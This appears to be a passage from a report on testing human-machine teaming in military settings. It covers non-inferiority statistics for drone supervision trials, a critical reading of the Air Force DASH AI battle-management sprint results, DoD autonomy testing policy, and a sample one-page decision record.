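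For rare events, a staged test may be more informative than a realistic one. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2022) recommends scenario-based methods for evaluating technologies that affect pilots' decisions. A team can write a failure it is worried about into a scenario and see what qualified crews do, without waiting years for it to happen. The crews will probably be more alert than on an ordinary day, so if several of them miss the failure, the problem is almost certainly real. If they all catch it, the team learns much less, because less alert crews might still miss it.

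The battalion could address the worst threat to its results in the simulator, before any trial on a range. For example, 16 operators could each keep a two-hour watch, with a shape appearing every 20 seconds and trucks making up 1% of the shapes. Each operator would see 360 shapes but only three or four trucks, far too few to measure how well he finds them. The team would still learn a lot about false alerts, such as how many unnecessary circles the drones fly under each rule and whether operators are still cancelling them in the second hour. If the veto rule still comes out ahead, the team could be much more confident in the advantage it showed in the shorter trials.

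## Using the results to decide

A command runs its road searches with two drones per operator and wants to move to four. Before the trial, it decided to accept the change if the share of trucks that operators found fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Each operator then worked with two drones and with four. On average, the share found was 2 points lower with four drones, and the differences between each operator's two scores had a standard deviation of 8 points.

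### Showing that a loss is small enough

A fall of 2 points is inside the limit, but another group of operators would have produced a different figure. The command needs to know how large the true fall could plausibly be. The usual answer is a one-sided 95% bound, which adds an allowance for chance to the observed fall:

upper bound = observed fall + t × (standard deviation of the differences / √operators)

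The multiplier t, from a standard table, is 1.80 for 12 operators and 1.71 for 24. If the true fall were as large as the bound, only about one trial in twenty would show a fall of 2 points or less.

| | 12 operators | 24 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fall | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Upper bound on the true fall | 6.1 points | 4.8 points |
| p-value of an ordinary test for a difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |
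| Fall of more than 5 points ruled out? | No | Yes |

The staff have made their case with 24 operators but not with 12, because with 12 a fall of 6 points is still plausible. Statisticians call the 5-point limit a non-inferiority margin, since the aim is to show that the new arrangement is worse by no more than a set amount.

The ordinary test for a difference can mislead in both directions. With 12 operators the result is not significant, so a briefing could truthfully report "no significant difference between two drones and four", and many listeners would take that as approval. The result would also not be significant with only four operators, although the bound on the fall would then be 11 points. With 100 operators, a 2-point fall would be clearly significant (p of about 0.01), but the bound would be 3.3 points, so four drones would be measurably worse and still acceptable.

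Planning such a trial requires a realistic estimate of the loss from adding a second pair of drones. If there is truly no loss, 18 operators give the usual 80% chance of showing that any loss is acceptably small. If the true loss is 2 points, the same chance requires 46 operators. The command that showed this with 24 was a little lucky, since its chance was about 55% if the true loss was 2 points.

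Suppose the team had planned for 12 operators, seen the bound of 6.1 points and then recruited 12 more. Because the team would have looked at the data twice, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.03 to claim that the fall is under 5 points. The 24-operator result has a p-value of 0.04 and a corrected bound of 5.2 points, so the same data would no longer support that claim.

### What the margin commits the command to

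A five-point drop in detection can be a small loss or a large one, depending on the starting rate. If operators find 90% of trucks with two drones, a fall to 85% means 50% more misses. If they find 60%, a fall to 55% means only 12.5% more. The staff should look at the margin both in percentage points and as a percentage increase in misses before the commander agrees to it.

The right margin also depends on what the command does with the people it frees. Suppose six operators must search 24 roads each morning, with one drone per road. At two drones each, they search 12 roads and find 90% of the trucks there, which is 45% of all the trucks if these are evenly spread. At four drones each, they search every road and would find 84% of the trucks even if detection fell by 6 points, so a 5-point margin would lead the command to reject a large improvement. If instead the convoy always uses the same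 road and the freed operators go to the motor pool, the command is giving up some of the convoy's safety to save labour, and 5 points may be too generous.

The losses a margin allows can also add up. If the command moves from two drones to four, then to six, then to eight, with a 5-point margin at each step, every trial may pass while detection falls from 90% to 75%. Comparing every new arrangement with the original two drones prevents this.

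An average can hide the operators who cope badly. With a mean fall of 2 points and a standard deviation of 8, roughly a third of operators will show a fall of more than 5 points. Some of that spread is run-to-run noise, but probably not all of it. The command could require each operator to qualify on four drones before moving to that number.

### Careless trials favour the new option

Carelessness in a trial usually makes a real difference harder to detect. In a non-inferiority trial this favours the proposed change, because anything that makes the two conditions look alike supports it. For example, four drones will look as good as two if scores hit a ceiling, or if an instructor quietly takes over two of an operator's four drones whenever the operator falls behind.

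A team can check whether a trial is sensitive enough to detect a loss in performance by adding a condition that should cause one, such as eight drones per operator. If operators find as many trucks with eight drones as with two, the trial was not sensitive enough to reveal a loss with four, and the command should not act on its result. The extra runs take time, but without them the team can't tell whether operators handled four drones well or the trial missed a loss.

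Analyzing every operator in the assigned condition is normally safer, but here it would count the operator whose instructor helped him as a success for four drones. Dropping him could also mislead if the operators who needed help were the weakest. The team should run the calculation with and without him, and claim that the loss is acceptable only if both bounds are under 5 points.

### The DASH experiments

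Commanders often have to judge from other people's trials, and the published results may omit information needed for this calculation. The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are one current example. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software companies and a team of military programmers write tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. The Air Force then compares crews or plans with and without the software. Its model of command divides the work into 52 decisions, and each 2025 sprint addressed one of them.

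The April 2025 sprint dealt with which actions are possible and permissible toward something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell seven-fold. The software answered more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones. Because the baseline always came first, practice may explain some of the gain. However, practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, so most of the gain in speed is probably due to the software.

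The July 2025 sprint covered choosing a weapon for a known target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, with similar accuracy. The officials' figures are hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that the machines were sixteen times faster. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that they took about 8 seconds against 16 minutes for people, or 120 times faster, and produced ten options against three. The two officials may have been describing different tools or different parts of the job, but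 a reader cannot tell which figure to use.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as one company's were, about 90 of every 300 would be invalid. Claude said that some options paired an infrared-guided weapon with cloudy weather. A crew that spent ten seconds checking each option would need 50 minutes per problem, which is longer than the unaided crews took to answer. The published accounts do not report how often the option a crew finally picked was valid, which is the useful measure. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm "would have" raised validity from 70% to over 90%. Developers who have just seen which answers were wrong can usually find a change that corrects them, so this figure is weak evidence until the changed software is tested on new problems.

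#### The planning experiment of September 2025

The task in the third sprint was to produce whole plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. Operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software's plans were ready up to 90% faster than people's, and the best tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes, and judges accepted 48% of their plans.

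Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken operators beyond their normal training and given them an hour. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% had put a lot of work into cleaning up the spreadsheets in its copy and translating the written guidance for its software.

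| What a decision-maker would ask | What the two accounts give |
|---|---|
| How many operators took part? | No number |
| How many plans did the judges score? | No number |
| Who decided whether a plan was viable? | The Air Force; neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software |
| How uncertain are the percentages? | No ranges |
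| How did the other tools score? | Nothing; the 97% belongs to one tool |
| How did crews do when they used the tools? | No score; one lieutenant called some outputs "about 80% solutions" |
| Did people know the task? | Mostly not |

If each percentage is a simple share of plans, a score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21. If the human score were 12 plans out of 25, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 67%, and the range would be wider if a few crews wrote most of the plans.

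The 49-point gap is nevertheless too large to put down to chance. It is decent evidence that software with carefully prepared data can beat hurried planners on problems outside their speciality. It is weak evidence of how planners perform on their own kind of problem, and no evidence about the arrangement the Air Force intends, in which people start from the software's plans and make the final choice. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

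A follow-up with the same staff and building could answer whether to field a tool. Each crew would plan with and without the tool, in random order, on matched problems, using the cleaned-up data both times. The developers would stop changing the software before the first scored run. Judges who had not seen the runs would score the plans, all typed in the same format. The Air Force could then check whether plans made with the tool scored at most 5 points lower on validity than those made without it and took less than half the time.

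#### Sprints in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three decisions, so that each run combined tools from three different teams. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the volume and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week. The main number is from Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team could do five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. By then his team had also practised for a week, and the developers had spent that week changing the tools to suit the operators. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was "ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

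Chaining tools also makes their accuracy more important. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the chain is right only about 73% of the time. A trial that tests one decision at a time cannot show how many of those errors operators would catch.

Another sprint followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs, runs with the companies' software, and a system that immediately gave vendors and operators measurements from each run, but it reports no results. Immediate feedback is a good way to improve software in two weeks, but runs with changing software do not test a single product. The sprints are useful to the Air Force for developing tools and writing requirements, but a commander should not treat their percentages as forecasts.

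### The best of several tools

When several tools are tested, the best one's score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose six tools are each right 85% of the time in the long run, and each is tested on 20 problems. The highest of the six scores will average 94% by luck alone, and there is a 69% chance that at least one tool gets 19 or more right.

| Tools tried, all truly 85% right | Average score of the best, 20 problems | Average score of the best, 100 problems |
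|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 89% | 87% |
| 6 | 94% | 89% |

Real tools differ in quality, so it makes sense to take the top scorer forward, but expecting it to repeat its score is a mistake. If the winner in the example faced 20 new problems, its average would drop to 85%. A second round on fresh problems, with only the winner and the crews, gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance.

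This bias may well account for several points of the 97% in the September 2025 result, but luck alone would not lift a 48% tool to 97%. The comparison was also lopsided, because it set the best tool against the average of the human planners. If six crews were each truly right 48% of the time and wrote 20 plans each, the best crew would score about 62% on average. The "up to 90% faster" figure is also a best case.

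The command with the four drones would make the same mistake if it tried four equally good screen layouts for the four-drone condition and reported the one with the smallest fall. The reported fall of 2 points would then understate the true fall by about a point on average. The bound of 4.8 has no margin for an error that large, so the command would have to test the chosen layout again.

### What the rules ask for

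Official policy sets testing requirements but leaves the choice of margin to the command. The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated ones, and its guidelines aim to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement. AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The directive also calls for realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, which a road search without decoys does not provide.

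A search with unarmed drones probably falls outside the directive until somebody connects the detections to a weapon. That boundary is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, tools that match weapons to targets, like those in the DASH sprints, might need the same testing as a missile that picks its own target.

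According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A trial team should therefore record which version of the directive applied when it wrote its plan.

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had pressed for designed experiments since 2010, now has fewer people to oversee such work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

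Testing may also move closer to the organisations that want to field the systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September 2026 that starts work on a command for autonomous warfare. The article names a joint task force as the body to watch for combined operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar robotics command its own authority over operational tests, though the provision may not become law.

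The argument for this arrangement is speed, because people who use the systems every day find faults quickly and can have them fixed. But it lets a body whose success depends on fielding a system decide whether the evidence is good enough. Many trials in this field used developers as operators or sponsors as judges, which made their results hard to interpret. A command can keep most of the speed and still ask an outside unit to score the main measure.

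A counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 goes further in favour of speed (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

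The memo does not apply to road searches, but the same reasoning could help the command with 12 operators, whose upper bound of 6.1 points narrowly missed the margin. If roads are going unsearched because there are too few operators, a three-month approval with close monitoring may be better than waiting for a larger trial. The danger is that people will report "no significant difference" in a small trial as low risk. An interim approval should state the upper bound and end on a fixed date unless renewed.

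Under the same memo, approvers must also use test results from other services when those results cover the same configuration and use. This is sensible for questions such as whether a battery catches fire, but findings about operators carry over less well from one unit to another.

### A one-page decision record

The people who ran a trial will move to other posts, and within a year or two everyone may have forgotten that it took place in daylight. A short record, kept with the decision, preserves the limits of the evidence. It should list the untested conditions as plainly as the tested ones, because commanders will be tempted to extend the approval to night searches.

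The record should also state how the command will check whether its decision was wrong. Because routine logs omit trucks that nobody reported, the command can pick one in twenty of the searched roads at random and have a second operator search them again with two drones. The trucks found in either search then serve as the reference list, though it will still omit any that both searches missed.

The trigger for stopping could be 15 or more misses among 60 checked trucks. If operators miss 15% of trucks, which is about the worst the trial allows, the check would reach that trigger by chance about 3% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the check would reach the trigger about five times in six, but at 20% it would do so only about one time in five. The check will therefore usually catch a serious failure but not a slow decline. On quiet roads, checking 60 trucks could take months,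 but the command can speed this up by parking some of its own trucks there.

The record below is for the 24-operator trial, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | One operator may supervise four search drones instead of two, for six months |
| Conditions tested | Two and four drones, approval rule, one software version, simulated roads in daylight, 30-minute runs, one truck in every 20 shapes; eight drones as a check, which cut detection by 14 points |
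| People tested | 24 of the command's 70 qualified operators, whom the team drew by lot and then invited; all reached the training standard |
| Scoring | An outside test unit scored the logs; the command's staff ran the sessions |
| Margin | 5 points fewer trucks found; the commander set it before the first run, when two drones found 90% |
| Result | 2 points fewer, with an upper bound of 4.8; nine operators lost more than 5 points |
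| Remaining risk | Up to 5 more missed trucks in every 100, and more for some operators; no evidence on night, rain, radio failure, decoys, long watches or a detector that stops working |
| Limits on use | Daylight only; each operator qualifies on four drones first; any operator may hand back two drones at any time |
| Data to collect | Drones per operator, every proposal and response, software version, link failures, and a second search of one road in twenty |
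| Return to two drones if | The second searches show 15 or more misses in 60 trucks, the software changes, or the six months end without a renewal |
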